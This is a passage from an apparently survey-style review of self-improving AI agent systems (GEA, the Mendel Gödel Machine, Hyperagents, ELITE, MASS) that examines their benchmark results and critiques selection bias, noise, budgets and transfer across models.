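Weng and colleagues compared GEA with a system modelled on the DGM, in which each parent sees only its own history. Each system made 60 agents on SWE-bench, GEA in 30 rounds and the other in 60. Both used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first two thirds of the run and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the rest. A full SWE-bench run cost about $13,000 with either system.

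| System | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| DGM-style system | 56.7% | 68.3% |
| GEA | 71.0% | 88.3% |

GEA's best SWE-bench agent had eight of the nine tools that the researchers identified as most important, while the other system's best agent had five. The four it lacked had appeared in the other system, but only in branches that didn't lead to its best agent. This fits the idea that discoveries go to waste when lineages don't share them.

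Weng and colleagues also report that 17 earlier agents contributed to GEA's best agent, compared with nine for the DGM-style system. This is partly because every GEA child draws on two parents and so has more ancestors to count. In another test, they put bugs into an agent's code and counted the rounds needed to repair them. GEA needed 1.4 rounds on average, compared with 5 for the DGM-style system, but GEA's faulty agent could study a working relative.

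The comparison controlled well for the number of agents and the choice of models, but not for the method of choosing parents, because GEA used its novelty rule as well as shared experience. The gain could come from either, and testing GEA with the novelty rule but no sharing would help show which. The paper also reports only one search per system on each benchmark.

The two SWE-bench scores may come from different sets of tasks. A score of 56.7% matches 34 solved tasks out of 60 but no whole number out of 500, while 71.0% matches 355 out of 500 but no whole number out of 60. If so, the 14-point gap could overstate or understate the difference between the two systems.

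### The Mendel Gödel Machine: comparing lineages

The Mendel Gödel Machine (Liu et al., August 2026) shares information more selectively. It keeps HGM's rules for when to make an agent and which clade to build on, but changes the evidence that an agent sees before it edits itself. The usual edit, clonal mutation, is based on one failed task. The system can also compare attempts in two ways. Reaction-norm mutation compares one agent's attempts at two tasks, and is named after the biological term for the pattern of traits that one genotype produces in different environments. Cross-lineage hybridization compares attempts at the same task by agents from different lineages. If both agents failed, the system edits the one from the stronger lineage.

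The system picks a kind of edit at random, using fixed weights, from those it has suitable evidence for. It is more likely to test agents on tasks that some agent has already failed, because this gives different lineages more tasks in common. None of the comparisons requires extra tests.

The argument for comparing attempts is that it narrows down the possible causes of a failure. Suppose a failed task depends on four of the agent's design choices, one of which is wrong. An editor that picks one at random has a 25% chance of finding the fault. If a second failure has the same cause but shares only two of those choices with the first, the chance rises to 50%. A successful attempt by another agent can also help by showing which parts of the approach were not to blame.

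Liu and colleagues prove that comparisons help in their toy model if the evidence is sound, and they simulate how much they help. When they set the benefit of comparison to zero, the system did about as well as HGM. The simulations can't show how large the benefit is for real agents, because they chose its size themselves.

In the experiments, both systems had 200 tests and made 24 new agents, all running on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. The two systems took about the same time.

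| Version | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Polyglot (subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 68.3% | 50.8% |
| HGM | 73.3% | 77.9% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 78.3% | 93.2% |
| Without reaction-norm mutation | not reported | 79.7% |
| Without cross-lineage hybridization | not reported | 74.6% |

The lead is only three tasks on SWE-bench but about nine on Polyglot. The comparison is better controlled than GEA's because both systems choose parents the same way and the last two rows report separate tests of the new kinds of edit.

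Those two rows are hard to interpret, though. Without cross-lineage hybridization, the system scored 74.6%, slightly below plain HGM, even though it could still compare an agent's attempts at different tasks. Without reaction-norm mutation, it scored only slightly above HGM. Taken at face value, these scores mean that each kind of comparison adds almost nothing alone, while the two together add 15 points. The two may depend on each other, but an unusually lucky run of the full system would produce the same pattern. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs.

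The Mendel Gödel Machine's best agent also scored highest on other benchmarks, which makes it less likely that it had merely adapted to Polyglot. On a subset of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, the initial agent scored 16.7%, the agent HGM evolved on Polyglot scored 13.3%, and the Mendel Gödel Machine's agent scored 26.7%. On tasks in several programming languages, the three agents scored 41.7%, 43.3% and 55.0%, respectively. The Mendel Gödel Machine therefore found a more widely useful agent in this run, but only repeated searches could show that it does so reliably.

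## When agents inherit a better way of improving

An agent can have successful descendants because its code is a good starting point that almost any editor could improve, or because the agent is itself good at making edits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's clade estimates can't separate the two, because they only count how many tests the descendants pass. The distinction matters for claims that self-improvement compounds, since that requires agents to pass on a better way of improving.

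### Task scores, better editors and acceleration

A system gets better at tasks if its later agents score higher. It gets better at producing successors if a later agent, given the same starting point and the same number of attempts, produces better agents than an earlier agent would. Its improvement accelerates if each generation improves more than the last with the same time and computing power.

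| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System with constant gains | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| System with growing gains | 20 | 22 | 26 | 34 | 50 |

Both systems get better at tasks, but only the one that doubles its gain in each generation is accelerating. The other gains five points every time. The doubling can't last long on a test with a maximum score of 100, because the system would reach 82 in the next generation and 146 in the one after.

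Neither row shows whether the system has become better at producing successors. Constant gains could come from an editor that never changed, or from one that kept improving while the remaining faults became harder to fix. To find out, researchers have to give the original and latest editors the same agent to improve. If, in ten attempts each, the original editor raises the agent's score from 20 to 25 and the latest raises it to 32, the editor has improved, whatever the overall curve looks like.

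### What the system is allowed to edit

In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), by Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, a meta agent writes new agents as code and tests them. The agents can improve for as long as the meta agent produces useful ideas, but the meta agent never changes, so it doesn't get better at improving them. Adding a second meta agent to improve the first doesn't solve the problem, because the second would then be the one that never changes. To avoid this regress, some part of the system has to edit itself.

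The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues presented in 2024, uses a short program called an improver. The improver prompts a language model for better versions of any program it receives and returns the best one. The researchers then run the improver on its own code. They score an improver by the quality of the programs it produces, so they select directly for skill at improving programs.

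In the DGM, the coding agent that attempts the benchmark also carries out the improvements, but a fixed diagnosis step determines what it should work on. Agents can therefore inherit better tools for carrying out that step's instructions, but not a better way of choosing what to improve.

*Hyperagents* removes this restriction by putting a task agent and a meta agent in the same editable program. Its system, DGM-Hyperagents (DGM-H), keeps the DGM's archive. When DGM-H picks a variant as a parent, that variant's meta agent can rewrite any of the program's code, including its own. The initial meta agent gets a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase, along with the locations of the code and earlier test results and the number of iterations remaining.

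### Why coding is a special case

For a DGM agent, editing itself is a programming task like those on SWE-bench. A better file-editing tool helps with both, so an agent's benchmark score is a reasonable guide to how well it edits itself.

*Hyperagents* uses poetry as a contrast, because an agent that learns to write better poems does not necessarily get better at changing its own code. If a system scores agents on their poems, a better meta agent does not immediately raise a variant's score. Selection can still favour that meta agent indirectly, because the variant's children inherit it and may write better poems as a result. But this takes at least one more generation, and the system must first choose the variant as a parent.

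The two skills overlap only partly, even in coding. SWE-bench gives an agent a description of the problem to fix, while an agent that improves itself without help also has to work out which of its many weaknesses to fix. In the DGM, a fixed diagnosis step makes that decision, so the agents never had to learn to make it.

### The Hyperagents experiments

On Polyglot, DGM-H used the same models, tasks and number of iterations as the original DGM. DGM-H's best score on the 50 training tasks rose from 14% to a median of 34% over five runs, while the DGM had reached 38%. On the full benchmark, DGM-H went from 8.4% to 26.7% and the DGM from 14.2% to 30.7%. DGM-H did about as well as the DGM without a diagnosis step written for coding. Making the meta agent editable brought no clear advantage here, as one would expect if learning to code already makes an agent a better editor.

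The next experiment reused paper review and reward design for a simulated robot, the two tasks from the test of sampling rules. The agents in each run had to improve at both tasks at once. In reward design, the training task is to make the robot walk forward, but the test task is to get its torso as high as possible, and jumping works best for that. Each system had five runs of 100 iterations, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet made the edits.

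DGM-custom is a version of the DGM whose diagnosis prompt the researchers rewrote for these tasks. The version with a fixed meta agent imitates ADAS. The table gives median test scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| System | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.510) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.090) |
| DGM-H with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) | 0.213 (0.180 to 0.348) |
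| DGM-custom | 0.590 (0.570 to 0.650) | 0.348 (0.305 to 0.385) |
| DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750) | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) |
| Human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

On both tasks, DGM-H did significantly better than the original DGM and the version with a fixed meta agent. Its lead over DGM-custom was not statistically significant, so an editable meta agent did roughly as well as adapting the DGM by hand. However, DGM-H's reward functions nearly always made the robot jump, while DGM-custom's often only taught it to stand tall.

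The initial agent scored zero on paper review because its output was in the wrong format, so measuring from zero exaggerates the improvement. Once the format is right, even a useless reviewer is correct about half the time. One evolved variant accepted 99% of the papers and was correct on 49% of them. The gain in judgement is therefore closer to a rise from 0.5 to 0.71.

The version with a fixed meta agent must have scored zero on paper review in at least three of its five runs, since its median is zero. The initial meta agent failed to fix an output format in 100 attempts, which suggests that it was a very poor editor, perhaps because its one-line instruction gave it little guidance. The experiment shows that DGM-H can improve on a poor meta agent, but it is weaker evidence on whether DGM-H would beat a fixed meta agent that was competent from the start. The comparison with DGM-custom comes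 closest to testing this, and the difference there could be due to chance.

The evolved meta agents did acquire useful habits. They recorded scores across generations, kept notes on what had gone wrong, and checked whether predictions were skewed toward one answer. In one run, the meta agent noted that variant 55 judged 63% of papers correctly but rejected too many. Variant 66 accepted 94% and judged only 52% correctly, so the next edit added explicit grounds for rejection. A diagnosis based on one failed task, like the DGM's, would probably have missed this problem, because a single wrong review can't show that an agent accepts almost everything.

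### Moving the meta agent to a new subject

*Hyperagents* tested whether these habits were useful elsewhere by transferring evolved agents to a third task, which was to grade solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The agent gives each solution one of four grades, and its score is how often its grades match those of human experts.

The measure, improvement@50, is close to the comparison of editors described above. A meta agent gets 50 attempts to produce better task agents from a given starting agent. The result is the best agent's test score minus the starting agent's, with the best agent chosen on separate validation tasks. The meta agent stays fixed during the 50 attempts, so the result depends on what it had already learned.

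They selected the agents to transfer by how much their descendants had improved:

growth score = average over all descendants of (descendant's score − agent's score) × 0.6^(generations between them)

A child that scores ten points more than the agent contributes six points to this average, and a grandchild with the same lead contributes 3.6. The discount grows with each generation because more of a distant descendant's improvement comes from the agents in between.

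A transferred agent might do well because its meta agent is better or because its task agent is easier to improve. To separate these explanations, the researchers treated each agent's history as a series of code changes and made two versions of the agent, one with every change to the meta agent removed and one with every change to the task agent removed.

| What the system carried over | Gain in each of the five runs | Median gain |
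|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the meta agent, and the result is consistent across runs. Agents that evolved under DGM-custom had a median gain of zero in the same test. These results are the clearest evidence so far that agents can inherit a better way of improving, as well as better code for the task.

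It is unclear how general the inherited skill is. The starting agents again scored about zero, and the initial agent did so because of its output format. With four possible grades, an agent that always gave the most common one would agree with the experts at least a quarter of the time, so a meta agent that had learned only to fix formats would show a sizeable gain. Reviewing papers and grading proofs also both involve judging a text against criteria, so some of what the meta agents carried over may have been knowledge of how to build a judge. Transfer to coding would have been a harder test.

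Inheritance also seems to have reduced the number of attempts needed more than it raised the final score. After 200 iterations with everything editable, runs that began with transferred agents reached 0.640 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference is not statistically significant. Another run combined an evolved meta agent with ProofAutoGrader, a published grading agent. The resulting grader was 60.1% accurate on the full benchmark, compared with 56.1% for the original ProofAutoGrader.

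*Hyperagents* states that its results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", because the tasks, the foundation models and the evaluation were all fixed. Progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations. The paper also measures progress per iteration, and evolved agents can make more model calls in each one, so even faster progress per iteration would not prove that the system was gaining more from the same amount of computing.

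### Predicting what an edit will do

All these systems have to test an edit to find out whether it helped. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, October 2026) added a forecasting program to DGM-H. Before a child is tested, the program gives a language model the parent's results, the proposed code change and the archive's history. The model predicts how the child will do on each task.

The meta agent gets one chance to revise its edit if the child's predicted overall score, corrected for the forecaster's usual bias, is below the parent's actual score. Suppose the parent scores 0.30 and the forecast for the child is 0.33, but recent forecasts have been 0.05 too high. The corrected forecast is 0.28, so the meta agent sees the predictions for each task and tries again. The system then tests the child, even if the new forecast is also poor.

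Every few generations, a meta agent also rewrites the forecaster using past forecasts and results. The new version replaces the old one only if it predicts a later batch of results better. The forecaster gets feedback much sooner than the meta agent does, because a forecast can be checked as soon as the child has taken its tests, while an improvement to the meta agent can be judged only by its descendants.

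Xie and colleagues averaged the best score found so far across 40 generations, so finding good agents early raised the result. On Polyglot, the median over five runs was 0.306, compared with 0.210 for DGM-H without forecasts, a lead of 46%. The lead fell to 10.9% when both systems were limited to the same number of tokens, because forecasts and revisions also use tokens. On 166 coding tasks that neither system had used, the selected agents' solve rate was 13.25 percentage points higher than the initial agent's, compared with 5.42 points without forecasts. On paper review, the lead over the same number of generations was smaller, at 5.9%.

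New versions of the forecaster beat the one in use in 19 of 28 comparisons. If the versions had been equally good, a result at least this favourable would occur about 4% of the time, so the forecasts probably improved. A forecaster that had evolved on paper review and reward design also helped more with mathematics grading than a new one did.

The system still tests every child, and leaves untested only the drafts that the meta agent goes on to revise. Revising these drafts before testing them could remove some stepping stones, since the rule singles out edits that look likely to lower the score. In the example of the two editing tools, a meta agent that forecasts well would predict that the new tool will fail with the old prompt. It might then rewrite the prompt as well and reach 55 directly, or it might abandon the new tool. In either case, the archive would never contain the agent that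 scored 30.

### Choosing edits without testing them on tasks

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, went much further in November by removing task tests from the loop altogether. Their system, ELITE (Explore-then-Integrate), repeats these steps:

1. A language model reads the agent's code and a short history of earlier changes, then proposes seven improvements.
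2. It implements each one separately, starting from the same parent.
3. Scripts reject any version that won't run or that lacks a required part.
4. The model compares the remaining versions, decides which of their features are compatible, and writes a new agent that combines them.
5. If the new agent passes stricter checks, including a trial of its main loop, it replaces the parent. Otherwise the parent stays.

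The researchers compared ELITE with the DGM and HGM, running each system three times with a DeepSeek model. The DGM and HGM used 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches, and the SWE-bench Pro scores below come from the same tasks. None of the systems used the other two benchmarks while evolving.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
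| Initial agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 | $8 |

ELITE nearly matched the other two on the tasks they had practised on, did better on benchmarks new to all three, and cost much less. With a Qwen model, it fell further behind on SWE-bench Pro but still led on the other two benchmarks.

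But the initial agent was easy to improve, so choosing well among edits mattered much less. The researchers went back to one run and tested the seven separate versions from the first generation that had produced an accepted update. Six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, so nearly any of these edits would have raised the score by at least 16 points. By comparison, the average edit in the DGM's logs gained about one point.

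After that update, the agent scored 81.7%. Four more accepted updates brought it to 86.7%, a net gain of three tasks out of 60, though the score fell twice along the way. ELITE couldn't detect those drops, and because it keeps no archive, it couldn't have returned to the better agent even if it had.

A run of mini-swe-agent, an established agent, with Claude Opus 5.5 is more encouraging. Its score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after one accepted update, 80.0% after three and 83.3% after six. The gains did not all come from one obvious repair, but this was a single run.

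ELITE provides no direct evidence that an update helps with real tasks, so developers find out only when they test the finished agent. It still needs some checks. When Ren, Rong and colleagues removed the scripts, the average score over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the initial agent's 62.7%. They also tried testing the seven versions on 30 tasks and keeping the best. In the only run of this variant, the score on SWE-bench Pro rose to 91.7%, but the scores on the other two benchmarks were lower than ELITE's. Testing seems to help most with the kind of task being tested.

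### Changing the weights as well

A better meta agent is still limited by what its foundation model can do. A few systems also let successors inherit new weights. SIA, introduced earlier, changes both the scaffold and the weights, using feedback from a separate model and automatic checks on the tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method, MASS, that relies on neither a separate model nor automatic checks. The same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model solves the tasks, judges the results and proposes the improvements.

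Each cycle of MASS has two stages. The first searches for a good workflow for each training task without changing the model's weights. A workflow is a text that divides the task among several copies of the model and specifies what each does, what it reports back and in what order they work. The search is greedy: the model tries a workflow, compares the result with the best so far, keeps only the better workflow, and writes another.

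In the second stage, the model carries out each task 18 times with its best workflow and ranks the results in a tournament. The researchers then remove the workflow from the prompts and train the model on records of the most successful attempts, so the new model learns to follow the workflow without being given it.

Lee and colleagues ran two cycles, training on eight artificial research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which took no part in the training, judged the results on three further tasks. The table also includes ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks from scientific research, and Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a command line.

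| Measure | Original model | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the original model | | 53.9% | 69.9% |
| ScienceAgentBench | 28.8% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.3% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| Agreement with the stronger judges | 73% | 91% | 93% |
| Attempts that delegated work to another copy | 1 of 110 | 48 of 110 | 87 of 110 |

The score on ScienceAgentBench rose by 2.9 points, more than the standard deviation between trials, which was at most 2 points. The score on Terminal-Bench fell by 2.1 points, about one standard deviation. The improvement in judging is more striking, because the model trained only on records of solving tasks. It also became better at designing workflows. When the original model carried out workflows written by both versions, the once-trained model's workflows won 64% of the comparisons. As with coding, learning to do the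 task apparently also taught the model skills it needed to improve itself.

A better improver again mostly saved time. Workflow search succeeded much sooner when a stronger model proposed the workflows, but the original model eventually found a clearly successful workflow for 11 of 12 tasks on its own.

Training a model on its own best work may raise the limit that a frozen model sets. When both versions followed the same workflows, the once-trained model beat the original in 71% of comparisons, so training added something that the workflow alone did not, at least on these tasks, 8 of which had supplied the training data. The rise in delegation, however, may only reflect the model doing by default what it could already do with a good prompt.

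Two cycles are too few to show how far the ceiling can rise. The second model beat the first in 60.8% of comparisons, while the first beat the original in 53.9%, which could mean that improvement is accelerating. But agreement with the stronger judges rose by 18 points in the first cycle and only two in the second, which suggests that it is slowing. Two of the self-training methods tested in *Socratic-SWE* improved for two rounds and declined in the third, a stage MASS did not reach.

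## Telling improvement from noise, extra computing and better models

Researchers usually report an evolving population's progress as the best score found so far. That score can never fall, even if every later agent does worse. In their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that repeated optimization alone doesn't establish recursive improvement.

A rising curve of best scores shows continued improvement only if the best agent really is better than the starting agent, including on tasks not used to select it, and if later record-holders really are better than earlier ones. The gain can be attributed to the population only if it also exceeds what a simpler method would have achieved with the same budget and foundation model.

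### How luck raises the best score

Suppose 80 variants all truly solve 40% of tasks, and each takes a test of 60 tasks. Chance makes their scores vary, with a standard deviation of

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 60) = 0.063, or 6.3 percentage points

The highest of 80 values from a normal distribution is on average about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant will appear to solve about 55%. The curve rises even though nothing improves:

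| Variants tested | 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score so far | 40% | 50% | 52% | 54% | 55% |

Choosing the highest score introduces selection bias because it also selects for good luck. The resulting scores look very much like those of a system that improves quickly and then slows down.

The bias is smaller if most outcomes are predictable. If every variant always solves 15 of the 60 tasks, never solves 27, and has an even chance of solving each of the other 18, the average is still 40%, but the best of 80 will appear to solve only about 48%.

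Luck can't explain most of the DGM's rise on SWE-bench. If all of its roughly 42 archived agents had a true success rate of 20%, the best would have scored about 31% on 60 tasks, far below the 50% that the best agent actually scored. But luck could easily explain smaller differences, such as the Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead of two tasks over the DGM.

### Testing again on other tasks

Staged testing reduces the bias by giving promising agents more tasks. If the luckiest of the 80 variants takes another 140 tasks, it will solve about 40% of them. The DGM pools both stages, which would give a score of about 45% over 200 tasks, so the bias falls from 15 points to 5. Some of the bias can return, because the system then picks the best scorer among the promising agents, which all take the same 140 extra tasks.

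Held-out tasks, which researchers don't use until the search is over, avoid this problem. They also show which agents have adapted to the particular tasks in the search.

The DGM's Polyglot run produced a real improvement, but the search score greatly exaggerated it. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search, but 30.7% of the full benchmark. These percentages correspond to 19 of 50 tasks and 69 of 225. If the 69 include the same 19, the agent solved 50 of the other 175, or 29%. By the same reasoning, the initial agent solved 14% of those 175, so the gain was about 14 points outside the main search set, compared with 24 points inside it.

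Gideoni and colleagues found a similar drop when they used ShinkaEvolve, ADAS and plain random sampling to design scaffolds for competition mathematics. Each method selected its scaffold using problems from 2024, and the researchers tested it on problems from 2025. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for all three methods, but by only about 5 points for a simple scaffold that asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. Harder problems in 2025 therefore probably explain only part of the larger drop. The simple scaffold also scored higher than all three automatically designed ones on the 2025 problems.

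When the researchers gave the best fifth of the randomly sampled scaffolds a longer test before choosing one, they found a scaffold that did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. They estimate that this approach costs half as much as giving every scaffold the longer test. For final results, they recommend at least 300 answers, which can include repeated attempts at the same question. Repetition reduces the noise from the model's randomness, but asking 30 questions ten times each still gives little evidence of how the agent would do on different questions.

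### Repeat runs

Repeat runs are needed to show that a method reliably finds good agents, since a fresh test of one agent can show only that this agent is good. Zhang and colleagues' three DGM runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) points out that each task in the 50-task set is worth two points. The reported figures therefore fit runs of 38%, 42% and 42%, so the published result was probably the lowest of the three.

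Three runs are still a weak basis for comparing methods. The greedy version of the DGM scored 30.0% in its single run, far below the other three scores, but by a *t*-test, a gap this large would occur about 6% of the time if the two versions were equally good and equally variable. Those three scores also come from the tasks used in the search, so repeating the run doesn't remove the selection bias in each score.

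Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) show in *Evolution or Illusion?* how misleading a single run can be. They tested three systems that evolve programs, running each system 40 times on each of five problems, with 200 iterations per run. Every run used GPT-5 mini. From the logs, they calculated the best score to expect from any smaller number of runs or iterations.

On a problem about planning cheap data transfers, AdaEvolve came first and EvoX last when each system had one run. With 40 runs each, EvoX came first. Its expected best score rose from 1.19 to 1.82, while AdaEvolve's rose only from 1.50 to 1.59. A system with erratic results benefits more from extra runs, so the better choice depends on how many runs are possible.

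If just one run out of 40 finds a high-scoring program on this problem, that is still a real discovery, because the program will get the same score every time. But a coding agent's high score on a noisy test may disappear when someone repeats the test.

The best way to divide a budget also varied. On another problem, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. With the full budget, EvoX did best when each run stopped after only 60 iterations. Starting a new run can therefore be a better use of money than continuing the current one, even when the current run still occasionally improves on its best result.

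### Does evolution beat simpler uses of the same budget?

More computing could improve the results even without inheritance. The DGM's main run cost more than twice as much as either of its two main baselines, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that better agents tended to cost more to run. They argue that a method that keeps improving is preferable to a cheaper one that stalls. That is reasonable, but showing that the cheaper method has stalled would require spending as much on it as on the DGM.

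Li and colleagues argue that if simple hill climbing explained the DGM's gains, the greedy version should have improved as much. This inference also depends on both versions having equal budgets and repeat runs.

The most direct test comes from Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* ("harness" is another word for scaffold). They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and allowed each method five attempts per task. The methods could see the benchmark's test results in one condition, while in the other the model had to judge its own work. The table shows averages over the three models.

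| Method | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts, choosing one | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Repeatedly revising the answer | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| Evolving one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Revising the scaffold separately for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% |

Evolving a shared scaffold did worse than making five separate attempts in both conditions. The second column overstates the gap, because the tests can pick out a correct answer from the five attempts, while the evolved scaffold is scored on only one. If any success in five attempts counts, evolution reaches 79.0%, still below the 82.0% for separate attempts.

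A good reply to this kind of comparison is that a better scaffold can keep helping with future tasks after a single search, while repeated attempts need extra computing on every new task and help only if something can recognize the right answer. But the scaffold's improvement has to carry over to new tasks, and here it didn't. When the researchers evolved scaffolds on 45 tasks, chose among them on 10 and tested the winner on another 34, the average was 63.2% both before and after.

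This experiment doesn't rule out gains from a long search with an archive. It tested one evolutionary method, which revised a single scaffold over five rounds, and its results are averages of only two runs.

Gideoni and colleagues also compared evolution with their simple baselines outside mathematics and scaffold design. One baseline, which repeatedly shows the model some of its working programs, beat AIDE, a more elaborate system built for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions with 24 hours for each. Both this baseline and independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimization problems, with 50 programs per method. The researchers also cite later work in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems, with hundreds of dollars spent on each experiment.

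Gains from human knowledge can also be mistaken for gains from a better search method. ShinkaEvolve matched its published circle-packing result in all three runs when its prompt included expert hints, but in only one of three without them.

Ordinary tuning can replace part of an evolutionary run. Pelleriti and colleagues took single programs from partway through runs on mathematical problems and adjusted their numerical settings with a standard optimizer. The tuned programs often matched or beat the best program from the full run. Some late gains may therefore come from adjusting numbers rather than changing the program's design.

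### Where repeated attempts fall short

Sampling more answers helps when a failure is due to chance, but not when the agent lacks something it needs. Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, found both kinds of failure. Their system repeatedly edits a "skill", a stored set of instructions for an agent, and keeps an edit unless it lowers the score on a validation set. They tested it with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

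With GPT-5.5, the evolved skill raised the score on SearchQA, a question-answering benchmark, by 2.3 points. Repeated attempts with the original skill came within 0.43 points of that score. On SpreadsheetBench, the evolved skill raised the score from 50.2% to 85.8%. Repeated attempts with the original skill fell 31 points short of that, even though a task counted as solved if any one attempt was right. The original instructions evidently caused failures that more attempts couldn't fix.

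Only 55 of the 388 proposed skills set a new validation record. The researchers then chose the best skill for each of 14 combinations of model and benchmark. They chose an evolved skill in 11 cases, and nine of those also improved the final test score. On LiveMath, GPT-5.5's validation score rose by 5.7 points, apparently two problems out of 35, but its test score fell by 6.6 points.

Changing the scaffold also helps in long games. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested agents on the 25 public games in ARC-AGI-3, where players have to discover the rules for themselves. Each method could take 2,000 actions per game. Letting an agent revise its memory, tools and instructions during a game, instead of only its approach, raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. Among other things, the agents wrote tools for comparing successive screens.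 Gains on a second set of games were smaller, from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

These results show that changing the scaffold can achieve more than refining the solution under the same limit. Each scaffold only had to work on the game the agent was adapting it for, so whether the improvements would help elsewhere is unknown.

### What counts as an equal budget

Systems can use different amounts of computing over the same number of iterations, so Xie and colleagues also compared them at the same number of tokens, counting tokens used to evolve agents and to test them. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for evolving agents, sets separate limits on the computing used to improve an agent and the computing the agent may use on each task. This prevents an evolved agent from winning just by making more attempts.

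Even tokens are an imperfect measure, because an agent in a long session rereads its stored history with little computation, while an evolutionary system sends many short new prompts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) therefore counts only tokens the model has to process afresh. On this measure, two evolutionary methods had an early advantage over Kimi Code, a general coding agent, but the advantage shrank as the budget grew, which a comparison at one small budget would not have shown.

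### Does the improvement survive a change of model?

Zhang and colleagues tested the DGM's best agents with models that hadn't run the benchmark tasks during the search. The scaffold stayed the same in each test.

| Benchmark and model | Initial agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
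| Polyglot, o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The researchers conclude that the improvements generalize across models. The SWE-bench results support this, but the Polyglot results offer little support. The Polyglot gain is just over one point, or about three of 225 tasks, which is well within the noise.

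The size of the gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet also needs careful interpretation. With the initial scaffold, this model did no better than its predecessor, so the scaffold was probably holding it back. The evolved scaffold fixed this, but one designed by a competent human might have done so too.

On Polyglot, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the initial agent's score to 32.0%, slightly higher than the evolutionary run had reached with o3-mini. The evolved edits may mostly have fixed problems that o3-mini had and Claude didn't. Changing models partway through a run therefore makes its score curve hard to interpret, as with Group-Evolving Agents, which switched to a stronger model for the last third of its run.

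Transfer between benchmarks was uneven. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the initial agent's 14.2% and nearly as high as the score of the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent. The gain on Polyglot is good evidence of a general improvement, but the gain on SWE-bench could easily be noise.

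Evolved scaffolds can still help 2026 models on some tasks. Iacob and colleagues' search with GPT-6 Astra gained about six points on held-out software tasks, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues found no average gain on held-out terminal tasks. They suggest that a command-line tool and a basic prompt are already enough for most terminal tasks current models can solve, although the models may also have trained on similar tasks.

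Even when a scaffold does help, there may be less room for improvement with the next model. VISTA, the human-designed scaffold that the ARC-AGI-3 experiments started from, reportedly gets perfect scores on all 25 public games with Claude Opus 5.

### The trouble with SWE-bench Verified

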